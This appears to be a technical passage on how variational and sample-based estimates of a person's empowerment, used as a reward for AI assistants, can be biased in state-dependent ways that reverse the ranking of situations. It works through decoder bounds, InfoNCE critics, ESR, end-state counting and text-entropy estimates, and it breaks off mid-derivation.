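# Estimator bias when computing a human's empowerment with variational mutual-information bounds

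## Empowerment, its estimates, and why the ranking of situations matters

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* as a general stand-in for usefulness: other things being equal, an animal or a robot does better in a situation that leaves it more options. Later researchers trained AI assistants to raise the empowerment of the person they are helping, so that the assistants don't have to guess what that person wants. An assistant can rarely compute empowerment exactly, so it relies on an estimate, which may be further off in one situation than in another. If these errors reverse the ranking of two situations, the assistant can steer the person towards the one where the person can do less.

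Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), explain the approach with a robot that operates four doors for a person who wants to go through one of them. A robot that tries to infer the goal may settle on the wrong door and leave the person stuck. It can instead consider how many different places the person could reach. The first door is too small for the person, the second leads to a place no other door reaches, and the third and fourth lead to the same place. Opening the second and third doors therefore gives the person access to every place they can reach, and opening the other two adds nothing. So the measure has to count distinct outcomes that the person can bring about, rather than open doors. Klyubin and colleagues had already noted that actions with the same effect may count as a single action.

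### From mutual information to empowerment

Let $s$ be the present situation, $X$ the person's next action (or a whole sequence of actions) and $Y$ the state of the world some steps later. The world determines $p(y \mid x, s)$, the probability of each later state given each action. Information theorists call such a set of probabilities a channel, as if the person were sending the message $x$ and the world were delivering $y$. The source distribution $p(x)$ gives the probability of each action. Mutual information is the number of bits that the later state tells about the action, on average:

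$$I(X;Y \mid s) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x,s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x,s)}{p(y \mid s)} = H(Y \mid s) - H(Y \mid X, s).$$

Here $p(y \mid s)$ is the probability of $y$ averaged over the actions, and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome in bits. The first entropy grows with the variety of outcomes. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, which is due to noise. In a room full of random events that the actions don't affect, both entropies are high and their difference is zero.

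The channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any source distribution can achieve, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later states:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y \mid s).$$

Because of the maximisation, empowerment measures an agent's potential. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, point out that the maximising distribution generally differs from the one the agent follows when it acts. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, likewise use the maximising distribution to score a state, not to predict what the human will do.

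In the simplest case, $n$ actions lead reliably to $n$ different states. Nothing remains uncertain once the action is known, so $H(Y \mid X,s) = 0$, and $H(Y \mid s)$ is largest when the person picks each action equally often. Each state then has probability $1/n$ and the empowerment is $\log_2 n$ bits, which is one bit for two actions and two bits for four. More generally, Salge and colleagues show that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, however many actions lead to them. Counting only the places beyond the doors, Du's person can reach two places, and so has one bit of empowerment, whether just the second and third doors are open or all four are.

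Noise lowers empowerment quickly. Suppose a person has two buttons, each of which produces its own outcome 70% of the time and the other button's outcome 30% of the time. If the buttons worked perfectly, the person's empowerment would be one bit. With this noise, 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain after a press, so the empowerment is only 0.12 bits.

### Effective empowerment

Most recent assistants leave out the maximisation. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, take the mutual information under the way the person actually behaves and call it effective empowerment. In their version $Y$ is a state at a random distance in the future, with near states likelier than remote ones, and the assistant maximises a sum over the whole interaction:

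$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(X_t; Y \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number below one, gives later steps less weight. Their reason is practical. A designer can collect samples of what this person does, and has no samples of what some more resourceful person would do in the same place. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, built a coding assistant on the same objective. They name two obstacles to using the original definition: the search over sequences of actions, and the difficulty of computing mutual information at all when states are complex or the horizon is long. Effective empowerment removes the first obstacle and leaves the second.

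Effective empowerment can never exceed empowerment, because the person's own behaviour is one of the source distributions in the maximisation, but it can be much lower. Someone with two working doors who takes the same one nine times in ten has an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits, against an empowerment of one bit, and someone who always takes the same door has an effective empowerment of zero. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) illustrate effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom holds a key. They say the key holder has more effective empowerment even if it chooses to stay in its room. That is true of empowerment, but their formula for effective empowerment uses the mutual information under actual behaviour, so a key that its owner never uses adds nothing.

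An accurate estimate of effective empowerment may be far below the channel capacity, and that gap is not an estimation error. From here on, "true value" means the exact value of whichever quantity the designers set out to estimate.

### Estimates, bias and variance

A standard algorithm finds the capacity to any precision when the number of actions and states is small and the channel is known. Few situations that involve a person meet both conditions. A grid world with five possible moves at each step has 3,125 sequences of five moves and nearly ten million sequences of ten. Outside a simulation, nobody can write down $p(y \mid x,s)$.

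An estimator is a procedure that turns a finite set of samples into a number. Its bias is the difference between its average output, over many fresh sets of samples, and the true value. Its variance measures how widely its outputs scatter around that average. Reducing one can increase the other. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) tested several estimators on artificial data whose true mutual information they knew. When the true value was large and the samples few, one estimator was right on average but its outputs varied widely, while another gave consistent outputs that were well below the true value.

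Many methods also need a learned dynamics model, which is fitted to data and predicts the next state from the present state and the actions taken. They need one because an estimate requires outcomes for a great many actions, most of which nobody has tried. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) describes an algorithm that may have to evaluate thousands of slightly different policies (rules for choosing actions). Running them all in the world would be impractical, so the algorithm runs them in a model. Salge and colleagues note that an agent using a world model obtains only an approximation of its own empowerment, and that the quality of the model can skew it. The learned parts of an assistant already in use are fixed, so any errors in them recur each time the assistant meets the same situation, and drawing more samples from the same model does not remove them.

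### When an error changes the choice

For any situation $s$, write the estimate as

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) = \mathcal{E}(s) + b(s) + \varepsilon(s),$$

where $\mathcal{E}(s)$ is the true value (of empowerment or of effective empowerment, as the case may be), $b(s)$ the systematic error and $\varepsilon(s)$ noise that averages to zero. Suppose that situation A is truly better than situation B. Noise aside, the estimate puts B first when $\mathcal{E}(B) + b(B)$ exceeds $\mathcal{E}(A) + b(A)$. Rearranged, the condition for this ranking reversal is

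$$b(B) - b(A) > \mathcal{E}(A) - \mathcal{E}(B).$$

The left side is the difference between the two errors, not the size of either one, and the right side is A's true advantage.

Suppose a human's empowerment is 2 bits in room A and 1.5 bits in room B. An estimator that falls short by 0.8 bits in both rooms gives 1.2 and 0.7, so the assistant correctly chooses A even though both estimates are far too low. If the shortfall is 0.8 bits in A but only 0.1 in B, the estimates are 1.2 and 1.4, and the assistant chooses B. The errors differ by 0.7 bits, which is more than the 0.5 bits that separate the rooms. The inequality also bounds the loss from a reversal between two situations, which can't exceed the difference between their errors, though an assistant that makes such choices repeatedly can lose that much each time.

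Myers and colleagues' learned scores determine empowerment only up to an additive constant, which they argue does not affect which behaviour is best. This is right if the constant is a true constant and every course of action collects it equally often. If an episode can end early, a constant bonus at each step favours behaviour that prolongs the episode. A larger concern is that the leftover error may not be constant. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a closely related estimator and writes the leftover terms as functions of the observation and the action.

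State-dependent error needs no exotic cause, and even plain counting produces it. One can estimate mutual information by recording how often each action and outcome occur together and treating the frequencies as probabilities. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the bias of this estimate as approximately

$$\frac{(r-1)(k-1)}{2n}$$

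for $r$ actions, $k$ outcomes and $n$ samples, in natural units (dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits). The bias is upward, and it grows with the number of combinations. Now compare the two unreliable buttons from earlier with a panel of eight buttons that do nothing at all, in a room where one of eight events happens at random after each press. The person presses all the buttons in a room equally often.

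| | Two unreliable buttons | Eight dead buttons |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.12 bits | 0 bits |
| Bias with 200 samples | 0.004 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Average estimate with 200 samples | 0.12 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Average estimate with 1,000 samples | 0.12 bits | 0.04 bits |

With 200 samples per room, the room where the person has no control gets the higher empowerment estimate. There are 64 combinations of button and event, and 200 presses fill them so unevenly that the events seem to depend on the buttons. According to the formula, the estimates rank the rooms correctly above roughly 290 samples. Assistants seldom count in this way. They use learned estimators, which often underestimate empowerment instead of overestimating it, but the same criterion applies.

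Statisticians face the same problem when they design experiments. They look for the experiment from which they would learn the most about an unknown quantity, which again means comparing estimates of mutual information. Huan and Marzouk (2011), in *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems*, observed that bias does little harm to the choice as long as it preserves the relative values of the designs. But Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, show a test problem with a known solution in which the bias of a standard estimator varies from design to design and hides the best one. Bias can also help. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) compares an estimator whose bias shrinks the differences between designs with one whose bias grows with the true value. The growing bias keeps the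 designs in the same order and widens the gaps between them, so noise is less likely to change which one is chosen.

A high correlation between estimated and true values is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated exact values of empowerment and a related score, the information that a person's behaviour reveals about their goal, for 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. The rankings agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement), but the two scores had the same best state in only 57.8% of environments. The disagreements were mostly mild, since the best state by the second score had, on average, higher empowerment than 98% of the others. Whether an assistant's mistakes are as mild depends on whether its errors are small everywhere or large in a few places, which cannot be determined from a correlation coefficient.

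### When the size of the estimate matters

So far the assistant has compared situations by empowerment alone. In practice it usually has other aims as well, such as avoiding collisions. Du and colleagues train theirs by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a numerical reward, and add the two parts together:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\text{human}}.$$

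The coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much ordinary reward a unit of estimated empowerment counts for. An estimator that halves every value preserves the ranking by empowerment, but it has the same effect as halving $c_{\text{emp}}$. Suppose the coefficient is one, situation A offers 2 bits of empowerment, and situation B offers 1 bit plus an extra 0.6 of ordinary reward. A scores higher on the true values, 2 to 1.6, but B scores higher on the halved estimates, 1.1 to 1.

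The weight on empowerment affected results in Du and colleagues' work on a simulated moon lander, where a software copilot shares the controls with a pilot. They tried coefficients from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. When they set the coefficient too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. They roughly approximated empowerment by the spread of the lander's final positions over random trial runs, so its scale was arbitrary. Tuning the coefficient by trial corrects for a scaling error as long as the scale stays the same. A new environment, a longer horizon or a different estimator can change the scale, and the old coefficient then gives empowerment more or less weight than intended.

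## How assistants estimate a person's empowerment

A person's actions reach later states partly through the assistant. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore define the channel by averaging over what the assistant does. If $a$ is the assistant's action, $\pi(a \mid s)$ its probability and $y$ the next state, then

$$p_\pi(y \mid x, s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(y \mid x, a, s).$$

Training changes $\pi$ and therefore the channel, so designers have to refit a learned estimate as the assistant improves. The estimates differ in what designers have to learn, what data they need, and whether they tend to fall above or below the true value. On average, a lower bound is at most the true value and an upper bound is at least that value, but several estimates in use are neither kind of bound.

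### Recovering the action from its outcome

Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the uncertainty about the action that the later state removes:

$$I(X;Y \mid s) = H(X \mid s) - H(X \mid Y, s).$$

Designers choose the source distribution when they compute empowerment, so the first term is easy to compute. The second term requires $p(x \mid y, s)$, the probability of each action given the resulting state, and computing it exactly means summing over every action that could have led to that state. In 2003, Barber and Agakov proposed replacing this probability with a learned model $q(x \mid y, s)$. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) applied the idea to empowerment in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* and called the model the decoder.

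The derivation takes two lines. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm gives

$$I(X;Y \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(x \mid y,s)}{p(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x \mid y,s)}{q(x \mid y,s)}\right].$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. A KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise, so dropping the term can only lower the total:

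$$I(X;Y \mid s) \;\geq\; H(X \mid s) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(x \mid y, s)].$$

The bound falls short of the true mutual information by exactly the dropped divergence. The two unreliable buttons each produce the other's outcome 30% of the time. If the person presses them equally often, a perfect decoder assigns the matching button a probability of 70%, and the bound equals the true 0.12 bits. A decoder that always assigns 50% gives a bound of zero. An overconfident decoder that assigns the matching button 90% gives −0.10 bits, although mutual information is never negative.

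To use the bound, a designer needs records of each action and the states before and after it. The bound uses the transition probabilities only to compute an average, so a mean over recorded outcomes can replace them. The guarantee applies to fresh data, since the estimate can be too high on the examples used to fit the decoder.

All this gives the mutual information for one source distribution, and empowerment needs the best one. Mohamed and Rezende look for it by alternating two steps, again following Barber and Agakov:

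1. Hold the source fixed and fit the decoder, so that it gives the highest possible probability to the actions that actually led from each start state to each end state.
2. Hold the decoder fixed and shift the source towards actions that the decoder can identify from their outcomes.

The second step has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x \mid s) = \frac{e^{u(s,x)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad u(s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x,s)}[\log q(x \mid y,s)],$$

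where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The bound then equals $\log Z(s)$.

Du's doors illustrate the two steps. Suppose the second, third and fourth doors are open, and the last two lead to the same place. If the person picks each of the three equally often, the mutual information is 0.92 bits. The fitted decoder identifies the second door with certainty but gives the third and fourth a probability of one half each. The values of $e^u$ are then 1, ½ and ½, so the new source uses the second door half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. $Z(s)$ is 2, and the estimate is one bit, which is the true empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende show that in any world without chance, an exact version of these updates reaches the optimum in one round from a uniform start, by weighting each sequence of actions by one over the number of sequences that end in the same state.

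For long sequences, the decoder assigns a probability to the first action, then to each later action given the one before it. Computation time grows linearly with the length of the sequence, whereas the exact algorithm's grows exponentially. The calculation assumes the person commits to the whole sequence in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a person who can react to intermediate states has at least as much capacity, so a lower bound for fixed sequences also holds when the person can react.

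Mohamed and Rezende's working algorithm departs from this scheme in ways that affect the guarantee. With continuous actions the source can spread out without limit, so they cap its entropy. The estimate becomes

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_x e^{\beta u(s,x)},$$

where $\beta$ depends on the cap. For discrete actions a cap corresponds to a $\beta$ of at least one, which keeps the estimate at or below the true value. A $\beta$ below one would reward randomness for its own sake, and a panel of $n$ dead buttons would score $(1/\beta - 1)\log n$ instead of zero.

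The sum over all sequences is also too expensive. Mohamed and Rezende avoid it by training two networks, $h(x \mid s)$ and $\psi(s)$, to satisfy

$$\beta \log q(x \mid y,s) \approx \log h(x \mid s) + \psi(s)$$

with the smallest squared error. Here $h$ stands in for the optimal source and $\psi(s)$ for the logarithm of the sum, so $\psi(s)/\beta$ estimates the empowerment of a state in a single pass through a network. But a regression can err in either direction, so this number is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same regression to help simulated robots learn from expert demonstrations, with single actions instead of sequences and the robot's own policy in the role of $h$.

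Mohamed and Rezende's main method uses recorded interaction instead of a dynamics model. They also tried versions with a model but found them less efficient. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) rely on a dynamics model in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*. When they don't have exact equations of motion, they first fit a model to sensor readings and control inputs. This model compresses the readings into a small internal state and predicts the next internal state from the current one and the action. To estimate the empowerment of a state $s$, the algorithm draws an action $x$ from the source, runs the model one step forward to get $y$, and computes $\log q(x \mid y,s) - \log p(x \mid s)$. The average of many such values is the decoder bound.

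The model lets the algorithm calculate how a small change in the action would alter the predicted state, and how that would alter the decoder's output, so it can improve the source and the decoder together instead of in turn. Karl and colleagues point out that the algorithm can't calculate these effects without a model. Maximising the bound over the source then only makes the source more random, which is why Mohamed and Rezende needed the entropy cap and the separate regression. The algorithm also uses the model to train a third part, the policy that the agent actually follows, to steer towards states with high empowerment estimates.

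The lower bound still holds for the channel inside the model, but it can exceed the true empowerment if the model makes outcomes more distinct than they really are. Both methods were also designed for agents that raise their own empowerment, so an assistant that uses them to estimate a person's empowerment needs a model that takes the person's actions as input.

### Contrastive scores, without a dynamics model

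Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), the method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, targets effective empowerment, so it has no source distribution to optimise. It learns a critic $f(x,y)$, which can give a pair any score, instead of a decoder, whose probabilities must sum to one.

The critic learns from a matching task. Take $K$ recorded pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and train the critic to score each true pair above the mismatched ones. The quantity to maximise, InfoNCE, is the same on average for every pair, so it can be written for the first:

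$$I_{\text{NCE}} = \log K + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{f(x_1,y_1)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f(x_j,y_1)}}\right].$$

Poole and colleagues, in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first proof that this is a lower bound on mutual information. Their proof starts from the decoder bound. Any critic defines a decoder,

$$q(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{f(x,y)}}{Z(y)}, \qquad Z(y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[e^{f(x,y)}\right].$$

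When this decoder goes into the earlier bound, $p(x)$ cancels and leaves $\mathbb{E}[f(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[\log Z(y)]$. The second term is awkward, because $Z(y)$ averages over every possible $x$. Since $\log Z \leq Z - 1$ in natural units, a simpler bound holds for any critic:

$$I(X;Y) \;\geq\; 1 + \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[f(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\left[e^{f(x,y)}\right].$$

We now add $K-1$ further values of $x$, drawn at random. They carry no information about $y$, so they leave the mutual information unchanged, but the critic can use them. We replace the critic by $f(x_1,y) - \log m$, where $m$ is the average of $e^{f(x_j,y)}$ over all $K$ candidates. The last term becomes the expected value of $e^{f(x_1,y)}/m$ for a $y$ that is unrelated to any candidate. The ratios $e^{f(x_j,y)}/m$ then all have the same expected value, and they average exactly one, so that expected value is one. This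 cancels the 1 at the front, leaving InfoNCE.

The sum in the denominator includes the true pair, so the fraction cannot exceed one, its logarithm cannot exceed zero, and the estimate cannot exceed $\log K$. With 256 candidates, the limit is 8 bits, whatever the true value.

In ESR the critic is an inner product $\phi^\top\psi$ of two learned vectors, one for the present and one for a future state. Training maximises

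$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\phi_i^\top\psi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_i^\top\psi_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\phi_i^\top\psi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j^\top\psi_i}}\right].$$

The first term matches each present to its future among $N$ futures, and the second matches each future to its present. Leaving out the $\log N$ terms only shifts the total by a constant.

A single critic of this kind doesn't isolate the person's influence, because the present situation predicts the future however the person acts. Myers and colleagues therefore train two critics. One takes the state $s$, the assistant's action $a$ and the person's action $x$. The other leaves out the person's action. At their optimum, and up to leftover offsets, they equal

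$$\phi(s,a,x)^\top\psi(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid s,a,x)}{p(y)}, \qquad \phi'(s,a)^\top\psi(y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid s,a)}{p(y)}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes $p(y)$, and the difference is the assistant's reward:

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a,x) - \phi'(s,a)\big)^\top\psi(y) \approx \log\frac{p(y \mid s,a,x)}{p(y \mid s,a)}.$$

The reward is high when the person's action made the resulting future much more likely than it would otherwise have been. If someone uses two doors equally often, the probability that they end up behind the one they chose is one when the choice is known and one half when it is unknown, so the reward is one bit.

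The training loop runs as follows:

1. The person and the assistant act together for an episode, and the algorithm stores the states and both sets of actions.
2. For each stored step, the algorithm picks a later state at a random distance as the true match. Other examples in the batch supply the mismatches.
3. It updates the three networks $\phi$, $\phi'$ and $\psi$ on the matching task.
4. It computes the reward and updates the assistant with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also encourages some randomness in the assistant's actions.

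The loop then repeats with a changed assistant, which changes the channel. ESR is model-free. Myers and colleagues compare $\phi$ to a sort of model, but it produces a vector for scoring and never generates a next state, so errors in a dynamics model cannot explain ESR's mistakes. Because it has no dynamics model, ESR has to observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside that person. Myers and colleagues used simulated people for this.

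The reward subtracts one critic's score from another's, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound, even though each critic's InfoNCE value is a lower bound. If the score without the person's action is underestimated by more than the score with it, the reward is too high. Song and colleagues use the same subtraction to measure the effective empowerment of language-model agents, but they first convert text into vectors and match only from present to future.

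ESR's reward also differs slightly from effective empowerment as Myers and colleagues define it, because their definition conditions on the state, while both critics also take the assistant's action as an input. Suppose the assistant secretly swaps the wires of two perfect buttons, at random, on half of all presses. The outcome no longer depends on which button the person presses, so the mutual information in the definition is zero. But given whether the assistant swapped the wires, the outcome identifies the button, and the reward averages one bit. ESR would score this assistant as highly as one that left the wires alone.

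Another slip concerns the geometry of mutual information. For each action, Myers and colleagues picture the resulting distribution over future states as a point, with the average distribution in the middle. Their Remark 3.1 equates mutual information with the KL divergence from the middle to the furthest point. In general it is the average over the actions that the person takes:

$$I(X;Y \mid s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x,s)\,\|\,p(y \mid s)\big).$$

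The average divergence equals the maximum only when the source distribution achieves the channel capacity. For example, a person might have two working doors and use the same one nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.15 bits for the usual door and 3.32 bits for the other. The average, 0.47 bits, is the correct effective empowerment, while the maximum is more than three times the channel's capacity of 1 bit. ESR's reward averages over the person's actual behaviour, so the mistake affects the geometric picture but not the algorithm.

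### Counting end states and measuring their spread

Du and colleagues estimate empowerment without learning anything. In a grid world where an assistant moves heavy blocks out of a person's way, they sample 1,000 trajectories from the present state, count the distinct final states of the person and the blocks, and take the logarithm of that count. This requires a simulator and a list of possible moves, but no data about how the person behaves. The assistant assumes that the person can step into any free neighbouring square.

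In a world without chance, only the number of reachable states matters, and the count gives a lower bound because a sample can't contain more states than the person can reach. The error is larger when the person has more options. If 1,000 end states are equally likely, 1,000 samples contain about 632 of them, and the estimate is 0.66 bits too low. If there are only ten, the samples almost certainly contain them all. Chance can make the estimate too high. In the room with eight dead buttons and eight random events, the samples contain all eight events, so the estimate is three bits, although the person controls nothing.

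Counting makes little sense when positions are continuous, because no two samples are exactly alike. So for the simulated moon lander, Du and colleagues use the variance of the final states across the sampled runs. They chose variance because it is fast to compute and real people were using the system while it trained. They state that it assumes equal noise everywhere and a strong signal relative to the noise.

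A textbook case shows why these assumptions matter. Let the final position be the sum of an effect of the person's action and some noise, both normally distributed. If $v$ is the total variance and $n$ the variance of the noise, then

$$I(X;Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{v}{n}.$$

When the noise $n$ is the same in every state, higher variance means more information, so the variance ranks states correctly even though its scale is wrong. When the noise differs between states, the variance may rank them incorrectly. For example, a state with $v = 8$ and $n = 7$ has twice the variance of a state with $v = 4$ and $n = 1$, but it offers only 0.10 bits, compared with one bit for the other state.

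Even when noise is equal, variance can rank people's empowerment wrongly if their outcomes form different patterns. Someone who can reach just two places, ten metres apart, has one bit of empowerment, and the variance of the end positions is 25 when both are equally likely. Someone who can reach ten places in a row, one metre apart, has 3.32 bits but a variance of only 8.25. Variance is neither an upper nor a lower bound on empowerment, because it measures how far apart the outcomes are, while empowerment depends on how many of them the person can tell apart and bring about.

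Yang and colleagues also rely on sampled runs in a grid world, but they estimate the mutual information between the user's actions over several steps and the final state. The assistant receives this estimate as its reward at each step. Yang and colleagues describe it as the effective empowerment used by Du and colleagues, but Du and colleagues' definition includes the maximisation, and their samples don't follow the user's own policy.

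### How predictable the person's next words are

The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues built suggests text while a person writes a program. The state $s$ is the program so far, $X$ is the next piece of text that the person writes, and $Y$ is the later text. Since the remaining uncertainty $H(X \mid Y,s)$ cannot be negative,

$$I(X;Y \mid s) = H(X \mid s) - H(X \mid Y,s) \;\leq\; H(X \mid s).$$

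The entropy of the person's next words is thus an upper bound on the effective empowerment of writing them. Ellis and colleagues estimate this entropy from the single text that the person wrote, as $-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(x \mid s)$, where $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to that text. If the model predicts the person imperfectly, the average estimate is the entropy plus a KL divergence, so it is still an upper bound on average. A single estimate can still be far too low. For example, if the person chooses one option 90% of the time and another 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when they choose the first option and 3.32 bits when they choose the second.

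Their method, Empower, uses this number to select training examples. It takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point. It then extends the completion one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) for as long as

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{completion} \mid \text{program so far}) < \eta.$$

The assistant learns to produce the longest completion that passes a threshold $\eta$. Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.32 with simulated programmers, which allows completions with a probability above about 80%. In their study with people they set it to 4, which allows anything above 6%. If each token had a probability of 98%, the first threshold would allow up to ten tokens and the second up to 137.

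Training an assistant on text with low estimated empowerment is meant to raise the person's empowerment, because the assistant writes this text in the person's place. Closing brackets and boilerplate follow almost automatically from the existing code, so a person who types them makes no real choice. If the assistant writes them and then stops, the person next acts at a point where several continuations are plausible and the choice affects what the program does.

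An upper bound supports the first half of this argument, because if the bound is low, the person gives up little influence by letting the assistant write the text. The second half has less support, because empowerment can be low even when the upper bound is high. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. The estimate also depends on the input to $\hat{\pi}$. Ellis and colleagues gave $\hat{\pi}$ only the code written so far, not the problem the code was meant to solve, so some steps that the problem makes obvious look like open choices.

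Empower needs only existing text, not a simulator, a dynamics model or any record of people accepting and rejecting suggestions. In these experiments, Google's language model Gemma wrote the text, which consisted of solutions to 4,138 programming problems. The choices that counted as predictable were therefore Gemma's rather than a person's.

The table sets out what each method estimates, on which side of the true value it falls, and what it assumes.

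| Estimate | Target quantity | Direction of bound | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder bound on recorded data | Empowerment, for action sequences fixed in advance | Lower; no guarantee once a regression supplies the value | The decoder comes close to the true probabilities of actions given outcomes |
| Decoder bound in a learned model | The same, within the model | Lower for the model, neither for the real world | The model predicts the effects of untried actions correctly |
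| Difference between two critics (ESR) | Effective empowerment, given the assistant's action | Neither | Both critics are near their optimum, and their offsets don't vary |
| Count of end states | Empowerment | Lower without chance, otherwise neither | Differences between end states are due to the person's actions |
| Variance of end states | The ranking of states by empowerment | Neither | Noise is low and equal everywhere, and outcomes form similar patterns |
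| Entropy of the next text | Effective empowerment of the person's next piece of text | Upper, on average | The language model predicts the person well, and unpredictable choices matter |

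## What theory says about bias and variance, and when they reverse a ranking

A lower bound does no harm to a ranking if it falls short by the same amount everywhere. But a shortfall has several causes, and each can be larger in one situation than in another. For the decoder bound, the distance between a situation's empowerment and its estimate splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) - \text{bound}(s) = \underbrace{\mathcal{E}(s) - I(X;Y \mid s)}_{\text{source gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x \mid y,s)\,\|\,q(x \mid y,s)\big)\big]}_{\text{decoder gap}}.$$

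The source gap arises when the action distribution used in the estimate is not the one that maximizes mutual information. The decoder gap is the KL divergence omitted in deriving the decoder bound. InfoNCE also has a sampling gap because it compares only a limited number of candidates, and this gap remains even with a perfect critic.

### Imperfect decoders

Suppose a person can reliably reach eight places from room A and four from room B, so the true empowerment is 3 bits in A and 2 bits in B. The decoder identifies the exact place in B, but in A it identifies only which half of the room the person ended up in and gives each of the four places in that half a probability of one quarter. Because the outcome fully determines the action, the divergence in A is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. The bound is therefore 1 bit for A and 2 bits for B, so the ranking reverses even though both numbers are valid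 lower bounds.

Designers usually fit one decoder to all situations. The decoder is then likely to fit best where data are most plentiful, so an unfamiliar situation would get a lower estimate than a familiar one with the same true empowerment. An assistant that follows these estimates would tend to keep the person in familiar situations.

The decoder bound also contains the entropy of the actions, $H(X \mid s)$. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* notes that if this entropy is unknown, one can leave it out and still compare how much different variables reveal about the same $X$. The comparison fails if the entropy differs between situations. A person who chooses evenly among four reliable doors has 2 bits of effective empowerment, and a person with a single door has none. A perfect decoder identifies the action with certainty in both cases, so without the entropy term both score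 zero.

### The actions a person actually uses

If a person always takes the same one of eight working doors, their effective empowerment is zero and the source gap is 3 bits. In a room with two doors that the person uses equally often, effective empowerment is 1 bit and the source gap is zero. An estimate from behaviour alone therefore ranks the two-door room first, although its capacity is 1 bit and the eight-door room's is 3 bits.

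A simple formula covers most cases. If the person uses only actions that the best source distribution also uses, then

$$\mathcal{E}(s) - I(X;Y \mid s) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid s)\,\|\,p^*(y \mid s)\big),$$

where $p^*(y \mid s)$ is the distribution of later states under the best source. The gap thus depends on how unevenly the person's habits spread the outcomes, compared with the best possible spread. For someone who takes one of two doors nine times in ten, it is 0.53 bits.

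The source gap is an error only for designers who want empowerment rather than effective empowerment. If they have data only on ordinary behaviour, the gap is a state-dependent bias, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this quantity the capacity margin and argue that it is not a defect in the person's behaviour. Achieving capacity requires randomising over actions, and people who pursue goals have little reason to do that. A person with one of $N$ possible goals needs at most $\log_2 N$ bits of the channel, whatever its capacity. If the goal is fixed and the person pursues it deterministically, the actions generate no information, so any positive effective empowerment comes from pooling data over different goals. An assistant that watches one person do the same task efficiently every day could correctly estimate an effective empowerment near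 zero, even if the person has many other options in the house.

Even a small gap can change which state ranks best. In the random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated, the gap averaged less than 0.09 bits, but the two quantities often had different best states.

### What a limited number of candidates can measure

The $K$ candidates in InfoNCE can be actions, as in the formula given earlier, or later states. Let

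$$r(x,y) = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

be the ratio that says how much likelier an action and a later state are to occur together than by chance. Mutual information is the average logarithm of this ratio over true pairs. A perfect critic has $e^f = r$, and putting that into InfoNCE gives

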